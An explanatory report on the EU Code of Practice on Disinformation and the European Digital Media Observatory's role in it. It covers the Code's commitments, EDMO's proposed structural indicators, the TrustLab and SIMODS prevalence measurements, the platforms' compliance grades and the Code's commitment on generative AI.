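# The European Digital Media Observatory and the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation

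## What is the Code, and what part does EDMO play in it?

The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation is a voluntary agreement in which online platforms, search engines, advertising bodies, fact-checkers and civil-society organisations promise to limit the spread of false and misleading content. The first signatories agreed to it in 2018, and a larger group rewrote it in 2022. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) is a network of researchers, fact-checkers and media-literacy organisations that the EU created in 2020 and still funds. EDMO has not signed the Code, but the 2022 text gives it a seat on the committee that oversees the Code and an advisory role in how signatories apply it and measure its effects. On 1 July 2025 the Code became a Code of Conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their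 services.

### The 2018 Code and its revision

The European Commission describes the first Code, from 2018, as the first time technology and advertising companies agreed on common standards of their own on disinformation. The Code was self-regulatory. The Commission started the process, but the companies wrote the commitments and faced no penalty for breaking them.

The Commission, media regulators and academics all monitored the first Code and made similar complaints. The critics included the European Regulators Group for Audiovisual Media Services (ERGA), which brings together the national media regulators. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) summarises the complaints. Some commitments were vague and others left out too much. The Code also had no measurable objectives, key performance indicators or independent verification of platforms' claims. (Park works at EDMO's Irish hub,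 so this is partly an account from inside the network.) A platform could report that it had acted against false content, and nobody outside the company could tell how much it had done, whether that was enough, or whether the report was true.

In May 2021 the Commission published guidance on how to fix the Code. The existing signatories and a broad range of newcomers then revised it, and 34 signatories presented the new version on 16 June 2022, more than double the number that had signed the first. The Commission did not formally endorse the new version but considered that, as a whole, it met the expectations in the guidance. By February 2025 there were 42 signatories, according to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's page *The Code*. The largest are Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. The rest include smaller platforms such as Twitch and Vimeo, advertising associations, fact-checking organisations,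 campaign groups such as Avaaz, and technology firms such as Adobe and NewsGuard.

### Commitments, measures and reporting elements

The 2022 Code contains 44 commitments (43 since the conversion) and 128 measures. Its chapters on advertising revenue, political advertising and manipulative behaviour such as fake accounts deal with disinformation directly. Others cover support for users, researchers and fact-checkers, and the rest set out how signatories report and who oversees the process. Throughout the Code, "disinformation" also includes misinformation, influence operations and foreign interference.

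Signatories don't have to accept every commitment and measure. Each one files a subscription document that lists those it accepts for each of its services and explains why it considers any others irrelevant to its business. It can drop a commitment later, after discussing the change with the other members of the Code's committee.

The Code's text has three layers. A commitment states an overall aim, measures break the aim into specific steps, and reporting elements set out what a signatory must disclose to show that it has taken them. Signatories who accept Commitment 27, for example, promise to give vetted researchers the data they need to study disinformation, through an independent body that can vet both the researchers and their proposals. This commitment has four measures and five reporting elements.

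| Measure | What the signatory promises | What it must report |
|---|---|---|
| 27.1 | To help develop the independent body, together with the Commission, civil society and data protection authorities | Its part in the process, with a detailed timeline and the practical outcome |
| 27.2 | To co-fund the body's development from 2022 onwards | How much it has paid |
| 27.3 | To cooperate with the body, once it exists, so that vetted researchers can use personal data | How it cooperates, and the number of vetted research projects it has worked with or given data to |
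| 27.4 | To run pilot data-sharing programmes without waiting for the body | The nature of the pilots, the number of research teams and, where possible, their topics or findings |

Only one of the five elements, the count of research projects under Measure 27.3, is a dedicated numerical indicator, and it depends on a body that did not exist when the signatories made the promise. A company could truthfully complete every entry under Commitment 27 even if no researcher received any data through the new body. The three layers make a promise much easier to follow up than it was under the 2018 Code, but they do not by themselves make it demanding.

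### What the reports contain, and what they cannot show

Very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report every six months. Other signatories report once a year. Signatories publish the reports in the Transparency Centre, a public website that they finance and maintain. All the large companies fill in the same template. Mündges and Park explain that ERGA's representatives drew it up in consultation with the signatories. The template is long, and the first reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, in early 2023, came to 859 pages.

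*Platforms’ Implementation of the CoP Commitments on Media Literacy, Research and Fact-checking*, an EDMO report by Cesarini, Ginsborg and colleagues (2024), counts 152 reporting elements in the template. Of these, 110 are qualitative, meaning that the company describes a policy, process or partnership in words. The other 42 are quantitative, which the Code calls service-level indicators. These are figures that a signatory reports about its own measures, such as the number of posts it labelled after a fact-check or the number of advertisements it removed, broken down by country where possible.

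Such figures measure activity, which is hard to interpret alone. If a platform labels twice as many posts as it did six months earlier, it may have become more diligent, or twice as much false content may have been circulating. The signatories recognised part of this problem and promised, in the commitment on fact-checking, to supply background figures to put their label counts in context.

A structural indicator is meant to answer the larger question. It measures disinformation itself, across platforms and countries, to show whether the Code as a whole is working. One possible measure is prevalence, the share of the content people see, within a defined sample, that is false or misleading. If prevalence fell while the Code was in force, that would at least be consistent with the Code having an effect, which no count of labels could establish. (It would not be proof, since prevalence can fall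 for other reasons, such as the end of an election campaign.)

The 2022 signatories did not yet have structural indicators to put into the Code. What they had was a promise to develop them, in Commitment 41, and a tight timetable:

- a working group within one month of signature;
- a workable proposal within six months;
- a published first set within nine months, with initial measurements to follow alongside the first full reports.

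Platforms were to supply the data, and the other signatories were to do the measuring. This partly provided the independent check that the 2018 Code lacked, but the measurements still depended on data from the platforms. Independent audits of the commitments were not introduced until the conversion in 2025.

### The departure of X

Twitter, now X, left the Code in May 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk. A signatory can leave by notifying the committee, and the Code continues to apply to the others. Twitter had probably lost interest some time before it left. Mündges and Park found that the company's only report under the 2022 Code had numerous empty sections, and that much of the remaining text seemed to come straight from its website. Its average score was the lowest possible, and for every measure they assessed, the company had omitted information it should have provided.

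The next round of reports, published in September 2023, covered only Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. X still had duties under the DSA as a very large platform, but it no longer had to report under the Code or supply data for the structural indicators. Those indicators are meant to describe the whole online environment, so they are weaker without the cooperation of a platform that size.

### How EDMO is organised and who pays for it

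The EU created EDMO partly to help public authorities assess the Code. EDMO Ireland's *About* page lists this as one of four purposes, alongside research on disinformation, fact-checking and media literacy.

EDMO consists of a central project, EDMOeu, and a set of national and regional hubs. The European University Institute in Florence coordinates the central project. According to EDMO, its partners in the second phase, which began in late 2022, included Aarhus University's Datalab, the Athens Technology Center and the Italian fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica. An Executive Board of representatives from the partner institutions runs the work. Paolo Cesarini chaired it as of October 2026, when he wrote *The Factory of Discord* for EDMO's newsletter. EDMO's charter requires board members to disclose their substantial interests in the information sector on appointment and then once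 a year, and a member who fails to do so after a warning may have to resign. A separate Advisory Council of experts, who sit as individuals, advises on strategy and monitors whether the board follows the project's principles.

EDMO counts 15 hubs, which together cover all 27 EU member states as well as Moldova, Norway and Ukraine. Some serve one country, as EDMO Ireland does, and others a group of countries, such as BROD for Bulgaria and Romania. Each hub is a consortium with its own grant. The Italian hub brings together the public broadcaster RAI, the news agency ANSA, the telecoms company TIM and several others under a university research centre. Luiss' *IDMO secures European funding from Digital Europe for the third time* puts the hub's latest project at about €1.3 million. EDMO's central project supports and coordinates the hubs, but they win their grants through separate EU calls for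 proposals. One call, reproduced in DevelopmentAid's *European Digital Media observatory (EDMO)*, required hubs to report at least once a year on how platforms carry out their policies against disinformation and how well those policies work, so much of EDMO's checking of platforms starts in the hubs.

Nearly all the public money in these arrangements comes from the EU budget:

- **Central project.** It started in 2020 with €2.5 million, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Understanding and fighting disinformation* reported. The second phase, which ran to the first half of 2025, had €4 million, according to a press release from EDMO (2022). For the third, the Commission offered up to €2.56 million in a tender that it announced in *Commission launches call for the continuation of the European Digital Media Observatory* (2025).
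- **Hubs.** The first eight shared more than €11 million, according to the European Commission's *Eight proposals selected to become the first hubs* (2021). Six more followed at the end of 2022 with about €8 million. In July 2025 a new hub for Ukraine and Moldova and six existing ones received around €8.8 million between them, as EU Reporter (2025) noted.

These three hub rounds alone add up to about €28 million, roughly three times what the central project has received or could receive over all its phases. The Athens Technology Center's *EDMO III* page describes the third phase as a shift from building a network to monitoring, early warning and joint investigations of disinformation campaigns. The Commission's announcement of the tender stressed the same kind of work, along with elections and public resilience, and did not mention the Code.

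The Commission and EDMO both state that the observatory and its hubs are independent of any national or EU public authority. The rules support this for editorial decisions and governance, but EDMO depends on the EU financially. The Commission decides on the central project's contract and also chairs the committee on which EDMO advises. EDMO itself has not signed the Code, but some of the bodies that do its work have. Pagella Politica is a signatory, and so is the think tank Globsec, whose Center for Democracy and Resilience was a subcontractor in the second phase.

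### What EDMO can and cannot do under the Code

EDMO's most important formal position is its seat on the Task-force, the Code's permanent committee. The Commission chairs it, and the other members are the signatories, ERGA (since succeeded by the European Board for Media Services) and the EU's diplomatic service. The full Task-force meets at least every six months, and subgroups meet in between. Its members agree the reporting templates, refine the structural indicators, prepare joint responses to elections and crises, and discuss whether the commitments need updating. Because they decide by consensus, EDMO can put an argument directly to the platforms but cannot outvote them, and a proposal that the large companies firmly oppose is unlikely to pass.

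Two provisions define EDMO's part in monitoring. In Measure 40.5, the signatories promise to keep improving the monitoring and reporting framework, "building in particular on feedback from the European Commission, ERGA and EDMO". In Commitment 41, they promise to work with relevant actors, including ERGA and EDMO, to develop structural indicators, and one of its measures requires the working group to consult EDMO. On this basis, EDMO assembled a group of volunteer experts and proposed a first set of indicators.

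Several of the Code's provisions on research and fact-checking also involve EDMO. Signatories are to consult it every year on whether platforms have obstructed researchers, and to make research funds available with its help. They must also consult it on their cooperation with fact-checkers and work with it on a shared repository of fact-checks. Membership of EDMO's fact-checking network is one way for an organisation to show that it meets the Code's standard for independent fact-checkers.

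All of these clauses commit the signatories to consult, cooperate or take feedback into account, but none lets EDMO demand a document or a dataset. By contrast, in the next measure, 40.6, the signatories promise to answer the Commission's reasonable requests and supply the information it needs to assess the Code. Commitment 42 also provides for special reports at the Commission's request during elections and crises. The Code gives EDMO no equivalent rights. If a platform leaves a section of its report blank, EDMO can raise the matter in the Task-force or publish a critical assessment, but it cannot make the company complete the section.

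EDMO also cannot fine or otherwise penalise anyone. When Cesarini and colleagues published their surveys of researchers, fact-checkers and media-literacy experts in 2024, they presented the results as expert opinion that might help regulators decide where to look, and said the surveys could not be the sole basis for enforcement under the DSA.

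## How did EDMO propose to measure whether the Code works, and what have the measurements found?

The Code gave its signatories nine months to publish a first set of structural indicators. In June 2022 the Commission asked EDMO to draft the set, and EDMO presented its proposal at the beginning of September, according to its second report on the subject, *Structural Indicators of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Nenadić, Brogi and colleagues, 2024). The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, a research centre at the European University Institute, drafted the proposal.

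### The first proposal and its critics

The 2022 proposal covered six areas:

- **prevalence**, or how much disinformation people see;
- **sources**, the accounts that publish and spread it;
- **audience**, the people who see it and interact with it;
- **demonetisation**, whether those who spread it can still earn money from it;
- **fact-checking**, including how much platforms pay for it and how many people it reaches;
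- **investment**, the money and staff that signatories devote to the Code as a whole.

EDMO proposed that platforms supply the data for each member state and that independent researchers analyse them. The number of people who saw false posts means little alone, so researchers would compare it with the number who saw the country's most popular news brands and the number who saw fact-checks.

EDMO published the proposal as a working paper, *Structural indicators to assess effectiveness of the EU's Code of Practice* (Nenadic, Brogi and Bleyer-Simon, 2023), which described it as a minimum and a first step. The data the platforms offered were insufficient even for this minimum, because they did not allow a satisfactory comparison between platforms. In January 2023, the platforms agreed to consider hiring an outside company for a quicker, smaller exercise.

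EDMO recruited volunteer experts through an open call. The group had 22 members by November 2023, according to slides from EDMO (2023), with backgrounds in fields such as network analysis, audience research and policy evaluation. EDMO interviewed 17 members between June and September 2023, and *EDMO experts’ feedback on structural indicators* (Chystoforova and Reviglio, 2024) summarises their views. The experts rated the proposal highly overall, though some thought it too cautious, and they suggested almost 60 new or altered measures. They doubted that platform data would be available, or valid if it was. They also pointed out that nobody had explained how structural indicators, service-level indicators and the assessments of signatories' reports fitted together. Funding was another concern, because some parts of the EU have far fewer researchers and resources than others.

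### The 2024 proposal, step by step

EDMO's revised proposal of March 2024 has four core indicators: prevalence, sources, audience, and collaboration and investment in fact-checking. Researchers would collect most of the data themselves through an API, an interface that lets outside software query a platform's records, and would no longer wait for platforms to hand over large datasets.

To measure prevalence, researchers would draw a random sample of public content in each country and language, weighted by views. EDMO suggested a sample of 10,000 views, adjusted to the size of the country. Researchers would work out what share of the sample was disinformation. They would record how many people each item reached, how those people interacted with it, how long they spent on it, and whether they came across it through a recommendation, a subscription or someone else's share.

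Weighting posts by views can greatly change the measured share of false content. Suppose 100 posts about vaccines circulate in a country and 10 are false. The 90 accurate posts get 1,000 views each, and the 10 false ones get 3,000 each. The false posts are 10% of all posts but get 30,000 of the 120,000 views, or 25%. A researcher who picks posts in proportion to their views will therefore pick a false one a quarter of the time. If the false posts had only 100 views each, they would account for about 1% of views.

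Each platform would also supply a list of the leading pieces of disinformation in each country, with 500 as an indicative number. Here the platform would apply its own definition of disinformation. For each item it would state:

- whether it removed, labelled or demoted the item, and under which policy;
- when the item appeared and when the platform acted;
- how many people saw it and interacted with it before and after that.

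This list would show how quickly a platform acts on content it already recognises as false, but not how much it misses. A platform with a narrow definition of such content might have an excellent record on its own 500 items, so the random sample serves as a check.

To study the sources of disinformation, researchers would group accounts by how many false items they had shared, then record their reach, network size, posting frequency, location, age and past penalties. EDMO also wanted them to examine superspreaders, the accounts whose false content gets the most exposure. Researchers would calculate the share of all exposure to disinformation that comes from the top few percent of spreaders, and look for signs that these accounts work together. If a handful of accounts produced most of the exposure, a platform could reduce it substantially by acting against them. Platforms would add figures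 on the influence operations they had detected, including the number of accounts in each and the action taken.

The audience indicator would describe, in aggregated and anonymous form, the users who see or engage with disinformation more than a set number of times, and compare them with the audience for popular news brands. Surveys would cover what platform data cannot show. The fact-checking indicator would combine the share of content that gets a fact-check, the time this takes, and what each platform spends in each country.

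### The indicators EDMO left for later

EDMO put four more indicators on an expanded list for further work: users' resilience (whether people can spot false content), demonetisation, disinformation that crosses platforms, and algorithmic amplification. It removed investment in the Code from the list and recommended that signatories report it as background.

Demonetisation had been one of the original six, and Nenadić and colleagues still thought it should be a priority, but only some disinformation earns money in a way outsiders can measure. Money also flows in both directions, since a platform may share advertising income with an account and earn from the traffic the account attracts and any advertisements the account buys. EDMO sketched a test based on 1,000 views of monetised content, but called it very limited and advised against using it. A month later, Allen and Lawson's *Proposal for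 an Assessment of Risk Mitigations for Algorithmic Amplification of Disinformation* (2024), written for EDMO, treated platforms' official payment programmes separately from money that accounts make elsewhere.

### The TrustLab pilot

The outside company, TrustLab, published the first measurement on 26 September 2023, fifteen months after the signatories presented the new Code. The platforms paid for the measurement and negotiated its budget and timeframe. It covered only two indicators (prevalence and sources) in three countries (Poland, Slovakia and Spain) on six platforms (Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube).

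TrustLab classed 8–9% of the accounts it sampled on Twitter and Facebook as disinformation actors, the highest ratios of the six platforms, while YouTube had the lowest. A second round in May and June 2024, which added France, sampled 18,385 posts and 10,654 accounts.

TrustLab took its framework from EDMO but chose its own metrics. It measured "discoverability" rather than prevalence. Its staff typed keywords linked to known false claims into each platform's search box and calculated the share of selected results that were false. In the 2024 round, this share was highest on Facebook and lowest on YouTube.

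Discoverability describes what people find when they search for a dubious subject. It does not account for how many people search, and most of what people see on these platforms reaches them without a search. A platform whose search function hides false posts could still recommend them to millions of users, and would then have low discoverability but high prevalence.

### How SIMODS measured prevalence

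For the next attempt, EDMO wrote the scientific focus of a call for proposals that the European Media and Information Fund (EMIF) published on 30 January 2024. The call was for projects that would test EDMO's indicators in several EU countries. EMIF funds fact-checking and disinformation research and has received substantial money from Google. The European University Institute, which coordinates EDMO, is also one of EMIF's partners.

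EMIF became the main funder of SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a project led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. Its partners are three other fact-checking organisations, the technology group Check First and the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. SIMODS also receives some platform money, because Google funds EMIF and owns YouTube, one of the platforms the project measures. But the platforms did not negotiate the project's terms, as they did with TrustLab.

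SIMODS covers the same six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published in September 2025, reports on a first wave of posts from 17 March to 13 April 2025. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, from 2026, covers October 2025. The method was nearly the same both times:

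1. Fact-checkers drew up about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral ("migrants"), and the rest were ambiguous or typical of false claims ("climate scam").
2. The team collected posts containing these words, 2.6 million in the first wave and 3.3 million in the second, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones.
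3. It drew 500 posts per platform and country, weighted by views.
4. A fact-checker labelled each post as false or misleading, credible, unverifiable (mostly opinion), borderline, abusive or irrelevant. A second fact-checker independently checked a fifth of them. In the second wave the two agreed 85% of the time.

Prevalence is then the number of false or misleading posts divided by the number that are false, credible or unverifiable:

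prevalence = false ÷ (false + credible + unverifiable) × 100

Science Feedback used the DSA's rules on researchers' access to public data to request a random sample of posts from all six platforms, and only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok granted API access too late for the first wave, but both TikTok and YouTube provided it for the second. X rejected the request in January 2025, saying the project did not qualify, and did not answer an appeal. The team collected posts from X with a commercial scraping tool instead. For Facebook and Instagram, it searched Meta's research library by hand, but the library leaves out most smaller accounts.

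### What SIMODS found

| Platform | Prevalence, spring 2025 (95% interval) | Prevalence, October 2025 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% (17.7–22.6) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) |
| Facebook | 13.4% (11.5–15.4) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) |
| YouTube | 8.5% (6.9–10.2) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) |
| Instagram | 8.0% (6.4–9.4) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% (1.3–3.2) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) |

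In both waves, about 43% of the false posts were about health, far more than were about the war in Ukraine. The most common false narrative in October was that diet or folk remedies can treat major diseases.

The formula excludes borderline and abusive posts. Science Feedback also published a broader measure that counts them together with false posts as "problematic" content, and on TikTok this came to 43% in October. It follows that false posts made up about 19% of all relevant TikTok posts. The 25% figure is higher because its denominator excludes borderline and abusive posts.

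SIMODS also compared low-credibility accounts, which had shared at least two false posts, with high-credibility accounts, which almost exclusively shared credible information. Low-credibility accounts had fewer followers on every platform but, except on LinkedIn, got more likes, comments and shares per post for each follower. In October they got about 2 times as many on TikTok, 4 times as many on Instagram, and around 10 times as many on X and YouTube. The figure for X had been about 4 in the spring, but the two X figures are not strictly comparable because the team could not go back far enough in X's interface to collect October posts from the most-viewed accounts and used posts from January 2026 instead.

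Science Feedback interprets this "misinformation premium" as a sign that algorithms amplify misleading content. Users may also simply react more to provocative posts, and a newspaper that publishes dozens of routine items a day will have low average engagement per post. On TikTok, the gap disappears among accounts of similar size, except for the largest. Low-credibility accounts gained followers about 3.5 times as fast as credible ones on X and more slowly on TikTok, with no clear difference elsewhere.

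The monetisation results are rougher still. In October SIMODS found signs of advertising income on 81% of eligible low-credibility YouTube channels, against 90% of high-credibility ones. On Facebook the figures were 22% and 51%. The spring results were similar. For YouTube, the team counted a channel as monetised if at least three of its last ten videos showed advertisements, which does not prove that the channel received any of the money. The Facebook figure for low-credibility accounts is 11 out of 51 and comes from lists that cover only video advertising. Even so, the gap of nine percentage points on YouTube would be surprisingly small if the platform were systematically cutting off advertising income to accounts that repeatedly mislead people.

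### How much weight the results can bear

A prevalence of 25% on TikTok means that about a quarter of the relevant, widely viewed posts on five contested subjects were false, once borderline and abusive posts are set aside. The figure does not cover everything people see there, and someone who watches mostly football and cookery will see a much smaller share of false posts. EDMO's own design called for a random sample of all public content, though its experts also suggested comparing false posts with others on similar topics, as SIMODS did. The choice of keywords probably raised the figures too, because fact-checkers dropped an ambiguous or misinformation-related keyword if its first 20 search results contained no viral false post.

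In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, members of the SIMODS team (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of keywords affects the prevalence estimates. They repeatedly redrew the keywords and posts from the first wave at random and simulated fact-checkers' labelling errors. The interval for TikTok was 17.9–22.6% with ordinary sampling error alone and 14.8–26.9% with all the sources of error combined. Most of the extra width came from the keywords. TikTok's interval was still above those of all the other platforms except Facebook, where there was a slight overlap, and LinkedIn remained lowest. The keyword test was possible only for TikTok, X and YouTube, so the narrower intervals for Facebook and Instagram understate the uncertainty.

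These wider intervals make the apparent rise on TikTok much less certain, because October's 25% lies inside the range for the spring. TikTok and YouTube, the only platforms where prevalence clearly rose, are also the two for which the team added API data in the second wave. The increase could be real or could come from the change in how the team found the posts.

Prevalence also varied widely between countries. In the first wave, Amarasinghe and colleagues put TikTok's prevalence at 43% in French, 19% in Slovak and 8% in both Polish and Spanish. Without France, the TikTok average would have been between 11% and 12%. A different team of fact-checkers judged the posts in each country, so differences in how strictly the teams judged may explain some of the gap.

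SIMODS does not measure intent. Fact-checkers can't tell from a single post whether its author believes that lemons detoxify the body or is only saying so to sell something, so the project uses the term "mis/disinformation". Its figures therefore cannot distinguish an organised campaign from a widespread mistake, although the Code calls for different responses to the two.

The biggest obstacle to judging the Code is the lack of a baseline. Nobody measured prevalence in this way before the Code began in 2018 or before it was strengthened in 2022, so the 2025 figures can't show whether the Code reduced it. Comparing signatories with X, which left the Code in 2023, doesn't settle the question either. Prevalence on X was lower than on TikTok and Facebook but higher than on Instagram and LinkedIn, all four of which belong to signatories. The platforms also differ in too many other ways for this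 comparison to isolate the Code's effect.

### What nobody has measured yet

TrustLab and SIMODS have covered parts of four of EDMO's eight indicators, in at most four of the 27 member states.

| Indicator | Measured so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | False posts on five topics | Random samples of all public content, except from LinkedIn; the platforms' lists of 500 items |
| Sources | Share of disinformation actors, engagement, follower growth | Superspreaders' share of exposure; influence operations |
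| Audience | Nothing | Who sees disinformation, and how often |
| Fact-checking | Nothing | Speed, reach and spending by country |
| Users' resilience | Nothing | Tests of whether people recognise false content |
| Demonetisation | Signs of advertising income on YouTube and Facebook, and of Google advertisements on websites | Actual income; account-level data for the other four platforms |
| Cross-platform disinformation | Which platforms low-credibility actors use (first wave only) | How false content moves between platforms; cooperation between companies |
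| Algorithmic amplification | Nothing directly | How much exposure comes from recommendations |

The companies alone hold most of the missing figures. On 12 January 2026, Science Feedback requested the income of individual accounts on all six platforms under the DSA's new procedure for non-public data. It had received no reply when it published its second report. But researchers could measure users' resilience without data from the platforms, by testing a panel of citizens in each country.

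## What did EDMO find when it checked the platforms' promises, including those on generative AI?

EDMO has also checked whether platforms keep their individual promises, mainly by reading the companies' reports and surveying researchers, fact-checkers and media-literacy experts. EDMO found that the reports were often incomplete and hard to verify, especially on support for researchers and fact-checkers. The most detailed grades, from June 2025, did not cover the Code's commitment on generative AI.

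### Gaps in the first reports

In September 2023 EDMO's Irish and German-speaking hubs published the CoP Monitor, an analysis of the first reports under the 2022 Code. Nine academics took part, according to FuJo's *Major Platforms Disinformation Fight Under Scrutiny in new CoP Monitor Report* (2023). Mündges and Park, who led the work, explain that two coders independently examined each measure and recorded whether the company had left out any information or data requested under the Code. The coders also scored each answer 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). The lead authors then settled the disagreements.

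| Company | Measures with missing information | Measures with missing data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| All five | 55% | 64% | 1.9 |
| All except Twitter | 49% | 58% | 2.0 |

Coders marked information as missing if an answer omitted even one relevant aspect, and data as missing if the company had calculated them in an unsuitable way. These percentages therefore do not mean that companies left half of their reports blank.

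The chapter on researchers scored lowest, with an average of 1.6 and missing data in 89% of the relevant measures. The chapter on fact-checkers was next, at 1.7. Political advertising scored highest, at 2.2, but Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had opted out of most of that chapter, saying they banned such advertising. Earlier studies had found that TikTok did not enforce its ban well.

Some answers did not address the question. Instagram, when asked about tools for media literacy, described a campaign that taught young people about privacy settings and screen time. Other answers were hard to believe. TikTok estimated that fake accounts made up 0.0067% of its monthly active users, while Meta's estimate for its own platforms was around 5%.

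The coders mostly checked whether companies had answered the questions, and only occasionally whether the answers were true. A company could therefore score 3 for fully describing a programme, even if the programme achieved nothing. *CoP Monitor published*, a summary by the German-speaking hub GADMO, notes that testing the claims would take more money, expertise and access to data.

BROD, the hub for Bulgaria and Romania, analysed the next round of reports in January 2024. It looked only at Romania, to find out where platforms applied the Code differently there than in other EU countries.

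### What researchers and fact-checkers experienced

In May 2024, EDMO's central project instead asked the people whom the commitments were supposed to help. Cesarini and colleagues sent all the hubs a 25-question questionnaire on media literacy and a 33-question one on research, both about what platforms had done in the first half of 2023. For fact-checking, they reprinted a survey that the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), an association of more than 50 organisations, had done of its members.

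Platforms had announced several new data tools, but very few European researchers seemed to be using them. Many did not know what the tools could do, and those who did faced cumbersome application processes and possible legal risks. Only Meta's CrowdTangle was widely used, and Meta had just announced that it would shut it down in August 2024.

The media-literacy experts rated Google's campaigns highest for quality and reach, followed by those of TikTok, Meta and Microsoft. Most campaigns were available in only a few EU languages or did not run in every member state. The hubs' own projects received little more than occasional one-off help. Fact-checkers complained that they could not search the automatic subtitles of videos for keywords. They also said that the platforms' systems for alerting them to possible disinformation worked very poorly in languages other than English.

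Cesarini and colleagues warned against ranking the companies on this basis, partly because the respondents were not necessarily representative of their professions. Companies can also keep the same promise in different ways. Meta pays fact-checking organisations directly under individual contracts, whereas Google gives money to EMIF, which chooses the projects.

### The grades of June 2025

Botan and Meyer (2025) combined the two approaches in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, working with EDMO's central project and its hubs. They covered the period from January to June 2024 and seven services of Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. They graded "compliance" and "effectiveness" separately, and both words are easy to misread.

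"Compliance" here means that a company's report was complete and that outsiders could verify it. Two reviewers per service checked the report against a list of questions, such as whether the company had given the number of labels it applied in the reviewer's country. They also checked each other's results and consulted outside sources where they could.

| Commitment | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
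|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media literacy (17) | Partial | Low | Partial | High or Partial |
| Tools to identify disinformation (21) | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
| Researchers' access to non-personal data (26) | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| Governance of access to sensitive data (27) | Low | Low | Low | Partial |
| Cooperation with researchers (28) | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
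| Cooperation with fact-checkers (30) | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| Use of fact-checks in services (31) | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| Information for fact-checkers (32) | Low | Low | Low | Partial |

Microsoft received the lowest grade on all eight commitments. Botan and Meyer add that this should be read in light of the particular risks of its services, and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had by far the lowest prevalence in the SIMODS measurements. Google did best on fact-checking because it described how it displays fact-checks in Search and on YouTube and how it tests their effect on users. But in June 2025, the month EDMO published this grade, Google announced it would remove the fact-check snippet from search results, according to the EFCSN's *Report September 2025* (2025).

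The companies are only partly to blame for their low grades on Commitment 27, because the commitment relies on an independent body that still did not exist when Cesarini and colleagues wrote in May 2024. Several companies cited pilot projects instead, including some that EDMO coordinated, but they published little about the results.

"Effectiveness" here means what experts thought of the platforms' efforts. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 91 experts from 25 countries answered a survey, each about their own field.

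| Support for | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Mixed | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Fact-checkers | Good | Poor | Good | Very poor |
| Researchers | Excellent | Very poor | Good | Poor |

The compliance grades and the experts' grades can conflict. TikTok got "High" for compliance on data access because it had published documentation for its research API and explained how to apply. The experts rated its data access "Poor", and one researcher said that the API's data did not match what scraping had found. Meta's reporting on data access was graded only "Partial", but respondents found tools such as its advertising library useful, which earned it an "Excellent".

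### How much the grades can tell us

The effectiveness grades are based on very few answers. There were 21 valid responses on users, 35 on research and 41 on fact-checking, and some platforms' ratings depend on one or two people. TikTok's "Poor" for data access is based on two mentions of its tools, and Meta's "Excellent" on 17. In the media-literacy section, some respondents gave an overall rating of "very poor" because they could name no tool or activity in their country. The overall ratings therefore don't distinguish programmes that work badly from ones that don't exist or that respondents hadn't heard of.

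Many respondents also had a stake in the answer. Of the 50 fact-checking agreements they reported, 36 were with Facebook or Instagram, so a good part of Meta's favourable rating probably came from organisations that Meta pays. But the survey's timing may have lowered that rating, because Mark Zuckerberg announced changes to Meta's fact-checking partnerships in the United States while the survey was open, months after the period under review.

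The compliance grades are also not always consistent. Botan and Meyer give TikTok "High" for media literacy in their summary but "Partial" in the detailed section, where they write that its reporting lacked the detail needed to back up its claims. They credit TikTok with publishing figures on how many researchers in each country use its data tools, then criticise it a few pages later for having no such figures. Their published list of questions does not show how reviewers turned answers into grades, so readers cannot tell which grade is right. The method also has no step for the companies to reply.

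A difference of one grade between two companies therefore means little. The broader pattern is more reliable, since the CoP Monitor had also given its lowest average scores to the chapters on researchers and fact-checkers, using different reports and a different scoring method. (The two teams did overlap, because Meyer had contributed to the CoP Monitor.)

Neither study could establish whether the platforms' measures reduce disinformation. Botan and Meyer repeatedly found that companies reported how many people had seen a label or campaign but rarely said whether it had changed anyone's behaviour. TikTok was a partial exception because it disclosed how often users cancelled a share after seeing a warning.

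DE FACTO, the French hub, has since published its *Annual report on compliance with the Code of Practice against Disinformation*, which covers September 2024 to June 2025, the last months before the Code became a Code of Conduct. EDMO's English notice describes the report's scope but not its findings.

### What signatories promised on generative AI

The Code's main provision on AI is Commitment 15. It applies to signatories that develop or operate AI systems and also spread AI-generated or manipulated content through their services. They promise to "take into consideration" two parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence: its transparency obligations and its list of prohibited manipulative practices. The commitment has two measures:

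- **Measure 15.1.** Signatories will have policies against prohibited manipulative practices by AI systems that generate or alter content. The text gives warning users and proactively detecting such content as examples.
- **Measure 15.2.** Signatories will have policies to ensure that the algorithms they use to detect and moderate content are trustworthy and respect users' rights.

This promise is weak because a company can take a rule into consideration without adopting it, and because the AI Act was still a proposal when the signatories agreed to the text in 2022. Both measures require companies to describe their policies, but not to report figures such as how many AI-generated posts they found or labelled.

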